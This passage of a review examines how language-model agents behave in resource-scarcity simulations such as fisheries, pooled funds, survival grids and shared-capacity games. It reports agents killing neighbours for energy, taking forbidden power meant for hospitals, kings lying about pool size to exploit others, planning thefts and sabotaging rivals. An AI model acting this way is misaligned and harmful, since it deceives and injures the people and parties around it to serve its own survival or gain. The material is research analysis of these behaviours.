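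The voted rule accounted for most of the difference, even though the agents themselves judged whether anyone had broken it. Seeing others' results helped little and may have reduced the rule's benefit. Gupta and colleagues suggest that agents copied those that had done well in the short term, and in a lake fishery these are often the agents that overfish.

The benefit varied by model. With only a voted rule, groups of GPT-4o lasted 16.7 rounds on average, compared with 32.3 for the other two models. Groups that started with selfish norms lasted 38.2 rounds, which implies about 21.5 for the altruistic and mixed groups. This may be because voting restrained selfish agents but did not make altruistic ones catch enough to eat.

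This experiment comes closest to testing whether rules work under scarcity, since the researchers varied both. Groups with neither a voted rule nor information about others did worst on average on both lakes. But the averages in the table combine the rich lake with the poor one, so they do not show how much the rule still helps when fish grow back slowly. The researchers removed punishment only from the formula-driven agents, so they did not test whether language model agents would follow a voted rule without the threat of punishment.

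### Elected leaders

A group can also delegate rule-making. Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, added leaders to GovSim. At the start of each cycle, a leader writes a policy for managing the lake, and all agents read it before they privately choose their catches. Afterwards, only the leader sees the true figures. The leader, which may lie, then writes a report on them and opens the discussion.

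The leaders have different personalities. An altruistic leader puts the group's reward ahead of its own, a prosocial one values both, an individualistic one mainly pursues its own, and a competitive one tries to do better than the others. In some groups, one leader stays in office throughout. In others, four candidates write policies and the remaining agents vote for one of them each cycle. Some groups have no leader.

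The table gives the results for eight GPT-4o agents whose prompts encouraged honesty. Runs lasted up to six cycles.

| Leadership | Average survival | Total harvest | Groups that lasted six cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9 cycles | 118 units | 0% |
| Permanent, competitive | 1.1 cycles | 101 units | 0% |
| Permanent, individualistic | 3.2 cycles | 165 units | 40% |
| Permanent, altruistic | 5.2 cycles | 182 units | 80% |
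| Permanent, prosocial | 5.8 cycles | 221 units | 90% |
| Elected (average of three mixes of candidates) | 4.5 cycles | 179 units | 63% |

Across all their experiments, Faulkner and colleagues found that groups with elected leaders survived 129% longer than groups without leaders and harvested 55% more. They also survived 35% longer than groups with permanent leaders, but this figure overstates the advantage of elections because the average for permanent leaders includes competitive ones that ruined the lake almost at once. Groups with a permanent prosocial leader did better than the elected average when the agents ran on GPT-4o, whether or not the prompts allowed deception, and in larger groups of GPT-4.1 agents.

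Elections helped mainly because they usually kept bad leaders out. In groups with one candidate of each type, altruistic and prosocial candidates won most of the votes, while competitive ones often got none. This protection was weaker when three of the four candidates were individualistic or competitive and the prompts allowed deception. GPT-4o groups of this kind lasted only 1.8 cycles, no longer than groups without a leader.

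The permanent prosocial leader is the most informative case. The leader was only one of eight agents and could not punish anyone, yet the other seven, which had no special personality, stopped emptying the lake. The leader's policy gave them information and a common plan, much as the sentence about a safe catch did in GovSim. In the groups with elections, by contrast, half the agents were candidates with personalities of their own, so some of the restraint came from altruistic candidates that caught little.

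Without penalties, agents who disliked a policy could ignore it. In the groups with one candidate of each type, competitive candidates took an average of 11.5 units a cycle, while altruistic and prosocial ones took 4.7. The safe catch from a full lake with average regrowth was 6.25. Candidates could still overfish after losing the election, and harvests were less equal than under a permanent prosocial leader.

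After each harvest, the remaining fish multiplied by a random number between 1 and 3, so every group had some poor seasons. But Faulkner and colleagues did not compare groups with lucky and unlucky draws, so the results show that leaders help on average, not whether they help when fish are scarce. They came closest to adding pressure by putting 20 GPT-4.1 agents on the lake. Without a leader, these groups emptied the lake in the first cycle of every run, while groups with elected leaders lasted 5.6 of the six cycles.

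### Do agents create monitoring and sanctions unprompted?

The researchers supplied the institution in all these experiments, whereas Ostrom's communities invented their own. Tuoti (2026), in *MASTOC-LLM*, built a simulation to find out whether language model agents also invent institutions. Three agents graze cows on a common pasture. At each step, an agent learns the state of the grass, the size of its own herd and what the others have done, then adds a cow, removes one or leaves its herd unchanged. Tuoti can also let the agents remember recent rounds and send each other short messages.

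In preliminary runs with Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, Tuoti identified four recurring patterns of collapse: "cooperative paralysis", "defection cascade", "overshoot-panic" and "hybrid architecture failure". How soon the collapse began depended on the length of the agents' memory, whether they could send messages and how developers had trained the model to behave.

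Agents in these runs show no sign of building lasting institutions on their own, but the design makes this difficult. The program already shows each agent what the others have done, so there is little monitoring left for them to set up. They also have no way to fine or exclude anyone. They can complain in a message or retaliate by adding cows, but the extra cows damage the pasture for everyone. Messages and memory give agents more information and perhaps a chance to make commitments, but do not change their incentives. Tuoti's results so far cover memory, messages and models, not richer or poorer pastures, so they do not show whether scarcity would make agents more likely to organise.

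Agents that can punish violators may still choose not to, because the punisher has to give something up while everyone benefits from the better behaviour that follows. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave agents this option in their shared-fund game, and reasoning models tended to contribute less and to opt out of punishing.

### One agent with a claim on everything left

Rules can also destroy cooperation. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah used a game to study what happens when a rule gives one agent more power than the other three. The game adapts a 2011 experiment with human participants by James Cox, Elinor Ostrom and James Walker.

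The doubling pool starts at its limit of $120. In the equal version, all four agents choose at the same time and can each take up to $30. In the boss version, three workers choose first. The boss then sees what each has taken and chooses, with the same $30 limit. In the king version, the king also chooses last but has no limit, so it can take everything the three peasants leave in the pool. In the final version, the king first tells the peasants the size of the pool, which they cannot check.

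The table shows the average number of rounds, out of twelve, that the pool survived for six of the eleven models. The last two columns show how much the king took in its first move when it could not lie, in dollars and as a share of what the peasants had left. People played only one round.

| Model | Equal | Boss | King | King who may lie | King's first take | Share of remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
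| GPT-4o | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 8.0 | $17.40 | 21% |
| o3 | 12.0 | 8.4 | 7.2 | 8.6 | $12.60 | 21% |
| GPT-5 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 2.8 | $25.80 | 35% |
| o4-mini | 8.8 | 4.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | $28.80 | 74% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 12.0 | 7.8 | 2.0 | 1.2 | $60.00 | 80% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.0 | 4.4 | 1.0 | 1.2 | $72.60 | 96% |
| People | – | – | – | – | $18.16 | 26% |

Across all eleven models, the share of runs that lasted twelve rounds was 35% lower with a boss than among equals, 73% lower with a king and 87% lower with a king who could lie. The pool was equally rich and grew back equally fast in every version. The versions differed only in the order of moves, the limit on one agent and the information available to the others. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a bad rule can ruin a resource even when it is ample.

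The boss version changes the least, since the boss can take no more than anyone else. But the workers act first, and the boss sees what they have taken before it decides. In GPT-5's groups, the boss took more than an equal share of the safe harvest in every round, the workers stayed within their shares until the last round, and the pool lasted. By the definitions used here, the boss defected but the group did not over-extract. An institution can therefore preserve a resource and still let one user exploit the others.

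A king weakens peasants' reason for restraint more directly, because whatever they leave in the pool may go to the king instead of growing back. Some GPT-5 peasants said cooperation was pointless when nothing limited the king. But the king's behaviour mattered most. The larger the share of the remaining pool a model took as king, the sooner the pool collapsed, and this share accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in survival time between models.

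Kings could also gain by lying. Across the six models in the table, they misreported the size of the pool in 108 of 115 rounds. Most announced less than there was, which encouraged the peasants to take less and left more for the king. Here the rule gives one agent control over the information the others need to manage the pool.

Four of the six models took a larger share as king than people did, although they had an additional reason to hold back. The models played for up to twelve rounds, while the 19 human groups played the king version once and nothing grew back afterwards. A selfish human king would have taken everything, because taking money from the pool earned a player slightly more than leaving it there. On average, human kings took about a quarter of what the peasants left. The percentages in the table rest on a corrected reading of the data. Borah gives $13.41 as the total that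 human peasants left for the king, but three peasants who can take at most $30 each must leave at least $30 of the $120. The figure fits the amount each peasant left of their own allowance, which means that about $70 remained.

Cox, Ostrom and Walker also ran a version in which the money began as private property. Each person started with $30 and decided how much to put into a group fund, and the king could then take from the fund. The possible payoffs were the same, but kings took only $0.63 on average, compared with $18.16 when the money was shared from the start. People evidently cared about who had owned the money. Borah did not test this version on language models, so it is unknown whether they would respect such a distinction.

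Borah did not vary the pool's starting size or regrowth rate, so the experiment cannot show whether the right to take the remainder does even more damage under scarcity. It might, because slower regrowth would give a king less reason to leave anything behind.

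## Do agents attack, steal or cheat when survival is at stake?

The king in Borah's game could hurt the peasants only by taking what they had left in the pool. Other simulations let agents disable, rob or kill one another, or take electricity that hospitals depend on. An agent can benefit from such direct harm even when the resource itself is in no danger. When Grok's agents kept requesting the same amount from a shrinking energy reserve, scarcity apparently just exposed a previously harmless habit. If scarcity also makes direct harm more common, then it changes how agents behave.

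### When it pays to remove a rival

Research that predates work on language model agents found that artificial agents could learn to fight when resources were scarce. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) put two agents on a map with apples. An agent earned a point for each apple it picked, and the apple reappeared after a fixed delay. The agents could also fire a beam. Two hits removed the other agent from the game for a set time but earned no points. Over 40 million steps, the agents learned by trial and error which actions brought them apples.

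The researchers varied how long the apples took to reappear and how long a removed agent stayed away, then counted how often the agents fired while both were in the game. Agents fired more when apples reappeared slowly and when a hit kept the rival away for longer. The only reward for removing a rival is time alone with the apples. That time has no benefit if apples reappear faster than one agent can pick them, and the agents did not learn to fight when this was the case.

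The apples regrew on a timer no matter how many the agents picked, so overharvesting was impossible. The game therefore isolates direct harm from overharvesting. In the later experiment by Perolat and colleagues, apples regrew only near other apples, so removing rivals also protected the supply.

Leibo and colleagues then matched peaceful agents with aggressive ones and compared their scores. When the game posed a dilemma, it was usually a prisoner's dilemma, in which each agent does better by fighting whatever the other does, but both do better if neither fights than if both do. An agent could fight out of greed, to have all the apples, or out of fear of being exploited by an aggressive opponent. A peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never gets time alone with the apples, whereas two aggressive agents take turns removing each other, so each gets some.

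Patience favours restraint on a shared lake, but it made agents more aggressive in the apple game. Agents with a higher discount factor fired more, because aiming takes time now and brings extra apples only later. Agents with larger neural networks also fought more. Leibo and colleagues' explanation is that hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples.

### Two agents and no food

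Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, gave language models a similar choice in a simulation where agents die if they run out of energy. The simulation is based on Sugarscape, an agent-based model from 1996, and takes place on a 30 by 30 grid. An agent uses 1 unit of energy per step if it stays put and 2 if it moves, and gains 50 from a food source. Agents can also use 150 units to reproduce, give energy to others nearby, or kill a nearby agent and take its energy.

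The agents see only the squares around them and remember three steps. Their prompt includes the rules that they die without energy and can "attack and kill" others to get more, but no instruction to try to survive.

In the harshest trial, two agents start next to each other with 20 units each, and the grid contains no food. The table shows the percentage of trials in which agents attacked or shared energy. For the last two columns, the researchers added a sentence telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game.

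| Model | Attacked | Shared | Attacked, "game" wording | Shared, "game" wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 0% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 16.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 83.3% | 0% | 100% |

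Every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, and the reported spread in the number of gifts also fits six trials per condition. GPT-4o therefore attacked in five of six trials, and in one of six with the "game" wording. Chance would produce a gap at least that large about once in 12 tries, so the effect of the wording is uncertain. The difference between GPT-4o's five attacks and GPT-4.1's none is more certain, because chance would produce a gap at least that large about once in 66 tries.

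Under infeasible scarcity, there is no food anywhere. An agent that stands still lasts about 20 steps, and one that immediately kills its neighbour lasts about twice as long before it starves too. The agents saw only a small part of the grid, so they could not know there was no food, and in many trials they searched for it together until both died.

One attacker sent its victim the message "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." Another said it attacked partly because the other agent had already attacked it, a reason that resembles the fear motive in the apple game.

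The trial cannot show that scarcity caused the attacks, because the researchers did not run the same two-agent trial with food. The nearest comparison is a separate 1,000-step simulation with food and up to 60 agents. In that simulation, GPT-4o's agents shared a great deal but occasionally attacked, and Gemini-2.5-Flash's agents also attacked. So at least two of the three models that killed when starving would also kill when food was available. The two settings differ too much in length and crowding to compare how often the models killed in each.

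GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked, although they are among the more capable models in Masumori and Ikegami's table. This does not fit well with their conclusion that larger models are more aggressive, or with their interpretation of the attacks as a survival instinct that models absorb from human writing.

In another test, the researchers told single agents to fetch a treasure from behind a strip of poison, and warned them that stepping on it would soon kill them. Gemini-2.5-Pro followed the instruction every time, although it had attacked in half of its starvation trials. Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4.1-mini followed it in only a third of trials, yet never attacked anyone. If one general drive to survive explained both behaviours, the models that avoided the poison should also have attacked, but only GPT-4o clearly did both.

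### Harm that survival did not require

*Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025) includes a comparison with plentiful supply, which the starvation trial lacks. In its simulation, DECIDE-SIM, four copies of a model try to stay powered for 13 turns, and each agent uses 1 unit of power per turn. An agent can draw up to 5 units a turn from a shared battery, or go to an access point for the city's electricity grid and take 10. The prompt forbids using the grid, on the grounds that it supplies hospitals and homes and that using it directly harms people. The prompt also states that the agent's primary goal is to survive.

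The researchers calculate that an agent needs 12.5 units for the whole run. In the abundant setting, each agent starts with 30 units and the battery holds another 30. In the moderate setting, both figures are 15, so an agent can survive in either setting without taking anything. In the scarce setting, both figures are 10, and all four agents survive if each draws 2.5 units from the battery.

The table shows how many times the four agents together used the forbidden grid, averaged over ten runs. The last column gives the share of agents that survived when supply was scarce.

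| Model | Abundant | Moderate | Scarce | Survival when scarce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.7 | 34.3 | 36.0 | 100% |
| o4-mini | 26.6 | 30.8 | 34.2 | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 19.7 | 27.6 | 31.3 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 70B) | 18.0 | 23.2 | 21.0 | 97.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 12.2 | 9.6 | 13.8 | 92.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.9 | 5.9 | 8.4 | 92.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.1 | 5.0 | 5.4 | 67.5% |
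| Mistral Nemo | 4.8 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.9 | 3.5 | 2.6 | 50% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 40% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 45% |

Most of the harm was unnecessary for survival. In the abundant setting, o4-mini's agents used the grid 26.6 times per run, although none of them needed any power from it. In the scarce setting, one use per agent would have kept all four alive even without the battery. Gemini 2.0 Flash's agents used the grid 36 times, so at most four of those uses were necessary.

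Some models did behave worse under scarcity. Mohammadi and Yavari sort the models into ethical, exploitative and context-dependent types, and count several as both exploitative and context-dependent. The four heaviest users increased their use by 17% to 59% from the abundant setting to the scarce one. Among the other seven, the researchers found a reliable effect of supply only for Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B, which still averaged less than one use per run.

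Averaged over all eleven models, use of the grid rose from 11.2 times per run under abundance to 14.4 under scarcity, so the harm under abundance was already more than three-quarters of the harm under scarcity. Differences between models account for about 96% of the variation among the 33 averages in the table. Supply, including its different effects on different models, accounts for the other 4%.

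Even the increase may result less from real shortage than from poor arithmetic. For the four heaviest users together, about 80% of the increase occurred between the abundant and moderate settings, and agents in the moderate setting still had all the power they needed. In one run, a Gemini 2.0 Flash agent on turn 5 called its power "dangerously low" at 16 units, when it needed at most 9 more to reach the end. GovSim revealed the same failure to plan, but here the agent overestimates its need and the mistake harms strangers.

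Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B left the grid alone, and as a result only 40% to 50% of their agents survived under scarcity. An equal division of the battery would have saved them all, but the models that refused to harm outsiders still shared poorly among themselves. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave energy away in most of Masumori and Ikegami's starvation trials but never transferred any in DECIDE-SIM, where transfers took more organising because both agents had to be at the same table.

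In another test, the program sent agents a message after each use of the grid saying that they felt strong guilt and wanted to put things right. When agents met and shared, a similar message said that they felt satisfaction. Under scarcity, Gemini 2.0 Flash's use of the grid fell from 36 times per run to 8.2, and Qwen 2.5 72B's fell from 31.3 to 6.9. Every agent still survived, so these models could stay alive while doing less than a quarter of the harm they had done before.

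### Theft and sabotage

*Survival Games* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gave the agent more freedom to decide what to do than experiments that listed killing a neighbour or taking power from a hospital as options. A language model plays a robot servant in a cut-off town with its owner and one other resident. Each has 15 units of food and can expect no more. Eating 3 units a day keeps them healthy, and eating too little eventually kills them. The prompt tells the robot that avoiding death is its top priority and that, morality aside, it is able to rob or steal from others.

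The researchers ran each of five models three times and used a language model to search the records for wrongdoing. The search found no killing, injury or theft. The robot running on DeepSeek-R1 averaged 4.3 violations per run, but 3.7 were "spying", a label that covered watching its owner for chances to get extra food. DeepSeek-V3 and o4-mini averaged less than one violation per run, and GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo had none.

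These runs provide little evidence about scarcity, because the robots died from eating too little while they still had food. They survived an average of 1.3 to 3.3 days, depending on the model, and left more than half of their supply uneaten. The researchers also ran no version with plentiful food for comparison.

Some models did plan thefts in a more extreme test. The robot had no food, its owner had 10 units and the other resident had 100. The researchers asked each model ten times to plan the robot's first day, and the test ended there. DeepSeek-R1's ten plans contained 36 violations, 17 of them thefts. o4-mini's plans contained two violations, both thefts, and DeepSeek-V3's contained none.

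The town had plenty of food overall in this test, so the robot's need came from unequal shares rather than a shortage. A plan is also weaker evidence than an act, since the robot might have asked for food first and received it. But the same three models had committed no thefts when everyone started with the same amount, which suggests that unequal shares may be more likely to lead to theft than a shortage that affects everyone.

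In *The Energy Society*, Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli (2026) varied the supply while keeping the rest of the simulation fixed. They used five recent models small enough to run on local computers. Three had about 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and two had 8 or 9 billion. All five shared one society for 30 rounds. Agents used energy whenever they generated text, and larger models used it at a higher rate. They earned 200, 500 or 800 units by answering exam questions correctly, and those who solved the same question split the reward. An agent that reached zero shut down until another donated energy to it.

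In half of the runs, the researchers prompted each agent to maximise its own energy, and in the other half to maximise the group's total. They then cut the number of questions, which they call jobs, from 12 a round to 6. The table shows how many of the 30 rounds each agent stayed active, averaged over five runs.

| Agent | Own energy, 12 jobs | Own energy, 6 jobs | Group's energy, 12 jobs | Group's energy, 6 jobs |
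|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E4B | 30.0 | 30.0 | 23.8 | 23.8 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 30.0 | 30.0 | 28.8 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.0 | 9.2 | 19.2 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 5.2 | 7.2 | 10.4 | 9.8 |

The small models did as well as before, and the results for the large ones were mixed. Agents with the group goal kept donating, mostly to revive others. Gemma spent 24% of its actions this way, down from 29%. Agents with the selfish goal never donated at either level of supply.

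The shortage was mild, however. Six jobs were still enough for each of the five agents to take one, so the cut reduced their choice but did not force any of them to go without a job.

In separate runs with the usual 12 jobs, Hansen and colleagues added a form of sabotage. An agent could spend 10 units to cancel the reward for one job, whoever solved it. Agents chose this four times in all, and each time the agent was Qwen3-8B with the goal of maximising its own energy.

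This is more reassuring about spite than about greed, because a purely selfish agent would hardly ever use sabotage. An agent that sabotaged used up its turn, so it gave up the chance to earn at least 200 units, and the others still had 11 jobs to choose from. The researchers did not test sabotage under scarcity, when cancelling one of six jobs would have hurt rivals more.

Selfish goals had a clearer effect on what the agents told one another. Before each decision, every agent recommended an action for itself and for each of the others. Agents with selfish goals more often recommended the same job to several others while choosing a different one for themselves. Anyone who followed this advice would have had to split a reward. Some of the advice may have been clumsy and not intended to mislead, but an agent gave up much less by offering it than by sabotaging others.

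### People who can seize a shrinking resource

Countries sometimes come into conflict over declining resources. In the Cod Wars, from the 1950s to the 1970s, Iceland and the United Kingdom confronted each other over Atlantic fishing rights. Economists can't let volunteers attack each other in the laboratory, so they represent violence as the option to seize a resource and destroy part of it in the process.

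In *Can Violence Harm Cooperation?*, De Luca, Sekeris and Spengler (2018) studied 116 students in changing pairs. Each pair shared a pool of 40 points, and whatever they left in it grew by 30% each round. A student could take 15% of the pool or a larger share, which was 23% if both students chose it and 25.5% if only one did. Either student could end the sharing at any time. If one did, the program destroyed part of the pool, split the rest equally and limited both students to a fixed, sensible rate of use from then on. The researchers called this option "chance" so that the word "violence" would not deter anyone from choosing it.

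For half of the students, a seizure always destroyed 60% of the pool, which made it a bad choice at any time. For the other half, it destroyed 60% of a full pool but less as the pool shrank, and nothing once fewer than 25 points remained. For them, a seizure became worthwhile when the pool fell below about 29 points. The pool would eventually fall that low if the game went on, because even a pair that always took the smaller share would shrink it by 9% each round.

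Students who could never profit from a seizure took the smaller share in 23.3% of their decisions. When a seizure could eventually become profitable, the rate was 12.1 percentage points lower, or about half. It was already lower in the first round, when the pool was full and a seizure would have been foolish.

One explanation comes from game theory. The threat of retaliation can sustain restraint on a shared lake, but it loses its force if everyone expects the sharing to end soon, and each player may as well take more now. Players behaved exactly this way in 24% of the games in which seizure was worthwhile. Expecting a future fight can therefore cause players to over-extract while the resource is still plentiful.

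The timing of the seizures helps to show whether students were responding to scarcity or to a chance to profit. The pool shrank for both halves of the students. Where seizing a small pool was profitable, seizures rose sharply in round 3, about when the average pool fell into the profitable range. Where it was never profitable, seizures became more common only around round 14, which few games reached. A shrinking pool alone did not make most students seize it, at least not until very late.

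A later experiment with groups instead of pairs supports this. In *Resource Depletion and Conflict* (Safarzynska and Sylwestrzak, 2021), each group had its own renewable resource and voted after each harvest on whether to fight a rival group for part of the rival's stock. In one version, both sides had an equal chance of winning. In another, the group with more resources left had better odds, so people harvested less to keep their group strong, and depletion made conflict more likely. In a third, the odds depended on how much each group spent on fighting. These groups spent more than self-interest could justify, harvested more, and exhausted their resource twice as often as groups with equal odds.

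Depletion encouraged conflict only in the version where a group's remaining stock affected its chance of winning. But these participants were risking small sums of money, and people in danger of starving may behave differently.

### Scarcity, the model or the menu?

Experiments with language models suggest that whether an agent attacks, steals or cheats depends most on the model. In Masumori and Ikegami's starvation trial, GPT-4o usually killed its neighbour, while GPT-4.1 never did in the same position. In DECIDE-SIM, behaviour differed far more between models than between levels of supply.

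Scarcity mainly increased the harm done by models that were already doing a great deal of it, by at most about 60%. No model in DECIDE-SIM went from harmless under abundance to seriously harmful under scarcity. Claude 3.5 Haiku's agents almost never used the forbidden grid, even though more than half of them shut down.

The effect of the available harmful actions and their rewards is harder to measure, because each group of researchers offered a different set.

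| Experiment | Harmful action | What the agent gains | What the agent gives up | How often agents used it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masumori and Ikegami | Kill a neighbour | All of its energy | Nothing the prompt mentions, and it can still move | 11 of 48 trials with the ordinary wording |
| Mohammadi and Yavari, scarce setting | Use the forbidden grid | 10 units, twice the largest legal draw | A turn, after another to get there | About 14 times per run |
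| Hansen and colleagues | Sabotage a job | Nothing directly | 10 units and the chance to do a job | 4 times in ten runs |

Agents used the profitable actions far more than the unprofitable one, as self-interest would predict. But the models also differed, so the table cannot show how much of the gap comes from the payoffs. Two other studies give cleaner evidence that the payoff from harm mattered in its own right. In the apple game, Leibo and colleagues made aggression more common just by lengthening the time a rival stayed away. De Luca and colleagues reduced restraint among the York students just by making seizures cheaper.

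A prompt that lists killing among the available actions may also suggest that killing is a normal move. Masumori and Ikegami found similar behaviour when they replaced "attack and kill" with "attack", but they did not test a prompt that allowed violence without mentioning it. In the energy-reserve experiment of Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, agents had no way to attack or rob one another, so the experiment does not show whether they would have. Institutions can also give agents a way to harm one another, as when Rehm's groups on the fatal lake voted members out.

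Attack rates vary so much between models that these results are a poor guide to newer systems. The most violent model tested, the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, killed in five of six trials. The April 2025 version of GPT-4.1, from the same company, never killed and was among the most peaceful.

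## Is demand above capacity exploitation or crowding?

An agent that kills its neighbour for energy clearly gains at the neighbour's expense. Seven electric cars heading for the same two charging points are harder to judge. Their software may be competing to go first, which would be exploitation, or it may have no way to settle whose turn it is, which would be crowding. Experimenters often measure both by how often demand exceeds capacity, so they cannot tell from a high figure alone which one they have found.

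### Seven agents and two places

Much of this research uses the El Farol game, which the economist W. Brian Arthur published in 1994. It is named after a bar in Santa Fe that is pleasant only when it isn't too full. Each person decides whether to go, without knowing what the others will do. In the general version, N agents share a service with room for C of them at once, and in each round every agent either asks for a place or stays away. If more than C ask, the service overloads. The places are all available again in the next round, so agents cannot deplete the service as they can a lake.

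Suppose there are seven agents and two places, a capacity-to-population ratio of 2/7, or 0.29. If each agent asks with probability 2/7, independently of the others, two will ask on average. The probability that exactly k of them ask is

(7 choose k) × (2/7)^k × (5/7)^(7 − k).

This gives no requests in 9% of rounds, one in 27% and two in 32%. Demand exceeds capacity in the remaining 32%, although no agent is greedy and the agents ask for the right amount on average. At least one place stays empty in 36% of rounds.

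A rota would prevent both problems, with two agents going in each round while the other five wait. But the agents would need a way to agree on the order.

### Small models that ask about half the time

In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) ran this game with seven small language models (124 to 410 million parameters) and one to six places. Johnson chose these models to represent devices, such as cars and hospital monitors, that run a model without a reliable internet connection.

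Each model receives only a list of how many agents asked in recent rounds, such as "3,1,2,4,", and predicts the next number. A program that knows the capacity calculates the probability the model assigns to demand fitting within it. The program then decides at random whether the agent asks, with odds that depend on that probability. "Followers" are more likely to ask when the model predicts that demand will fit, and "anti-followers" when it predicts an overload.

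Agents that asked gain a point when demand fits within capacity and lose one during an overload, while agents that stayed away get the opposite result.

Johnson compared five populations of agents. In the simplest, the agents were identical and never changed their behaviour. The others added learning, a mixture of models, or both, and the most sophisticated also grouped agents with similar dispositions. When the service had three places or fewer, the simplest population overloaded it least. When it had four or more, the two most sophisticated populations overloaded it least. The ranking changed at a capacity-to-population ratio of about 0.5, and Johnson found a similar change with 11 and 15 agents.

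The comparison favours the simplest population, whose agents Johnson built to ask with probability C/N, as in the worked case above. Setting that probability requires knowing both the capacity and the number of agents. The other agents never learn either figure, although the program uses the capacity to turn their forecasts into decisions.

A fairer comparison might be with agents that know nothing and toss an ordinary coin each round. The table shows how often seven independent agents would overload the service under each rule.

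| Places | Each asks with probability C/7 | Each tosses a fair coin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% |
| 6 | 34% | 1% |

The two columns cross between three and four places, at a ratio of about 0.5. With one place, Johnson's most sophisticated population overloaded the service in 91.5% of rounds, close to the 94% for coin tosses. When places were plentiful, its agents still made only three or four requests a round. Much of the crossover could come from agents asking about half the time regardless of supply, much as Grok's agents kept requesting the same amount from a shrinking energy reserve. Johnson's agents rarely overloaded the service when capacity was ample, but three or four requests for six places leave at least two empty.

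Johnson also reports that some individuals profit while the system fails. With one place, followers in the most sophisticated population won 84% of rounds. But an agent that asks can win only when there is no overload, which happened in 8.5% of rounds. The followers must therefore have won at least three-quarters of all rounds by staying away while others asked. They scored points but rarely got the place, so a hospital monitor with this record would hardly ever transmit its data.

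Johnson calls the groups "tribes", after the novel *Lord of the Flies*. There were typically two opposing tribes of three and one agent on its own. With two places, grouping reduced overload by about 12 percentage points, because it kept larger blocs from asking together. The program sets the grouping rules, and Johnson leaves open whether agents would form such groups themselves. Agents also had no way to keep a rival out, so the game could not show whether they would try.

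### Larger models in the same game

In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) gave commercial models the rules in words. In each prompt, they gave the agent the number of agents, the capacity and recent attendance, and told it to score as often as possible. The scoring was the same as in Johnson's experiment. They ran the game 43 times with three or four agents, for 30 to 100 rounds.

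With four agents and two places, larger models such as GPT-4-turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded the service in 72.5% of rounds. Smaller models such as GPT-3.5-turbo and Claude 3 Haiku overloaded it in 53.8%. Four agents that each requested a place with probability C/N, here one half, would have overloaded it in 31.25%.

However, the scoring does not reward agents for asking at that rate. If three agents ask for the two places and one withdraws, the overload ends. The agent that withdrew still loses a point, because the scoring rewards staying away only during an overload. An agent maximising its own score should therefore ask more than half the time.

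In equilibrium, asking and staying away win equally often. If each agent asks with probability p, this happens when

(1 − p)²(1 + 2p) = p³.

The left side is the chance that at most one of the other three agents asks, which leaves room for one more, and the right side is the chance that all three ask, in which case staying away wins. The solution is p ≈ 0.65, which produces an overload in 57% of rounds. The smaller models therefore behaved much as independent, self-interested agents would.

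The larger models asked so often that they lowered their own scores, so greed is a poor explanation for the excess requests. If four independent agents produced an overload in 72.5% of rounds, each would be asking about 74% of the time. Asking would then win 17% of the time, compared with 41% for not asking.

Mori and Johnson acknowledge that the difference between larger and smaller models is also uncertain, because the runs differed in other ways too. They gave many agents personalities, which had a large effect. With three agents and one place, groups of optimists overloaded the service in 89% of rounds, while groups of cautious agents did so in 25%.

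Mori and Johnson used a statistical method to sort the 154 agents into three types.

| Type | Share of agents | Rounds in which they asked | Rounds in which they asked and an overload occurred | Average longest wait for a place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunistic | 48% | 85% | 74% | 35 rounds |
| Aggressive | 27% | 59% | 21% | 11 rounds |
| Conservative | 25% | 20% | 18% | 74 rounds |

These figures do not measure the motives implied by the type names. "Aggressive" agents contributed much less to overloads than "opportunistic" ones and got a place more reliably. The types also partly reflect the prompts, since 73% of optimists were opportunistic and 58% of cautious agents were conservative.

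One batch of runs with four large models casts further doubt on the 72.5% overload rate. It takes at least three requests to overload two places, so at that rate the four agents must have made requests during overloads in at least 54% of rounds on average. But 19 of the batch's 20 agents belonged to the aggressive type, whose members did so in only 21% of rounds on average.

### When asking for more pays

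Self-interest can also cause overload. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this with five agents sharing a server that had a capacity of 20 teraflops, a measure of computing speed. Each agent requested between 2 and 8 teraflops per round. If the total T was above 20, the server multiplied each request by (20/T)², so the agents lost more the further they went over the limit.

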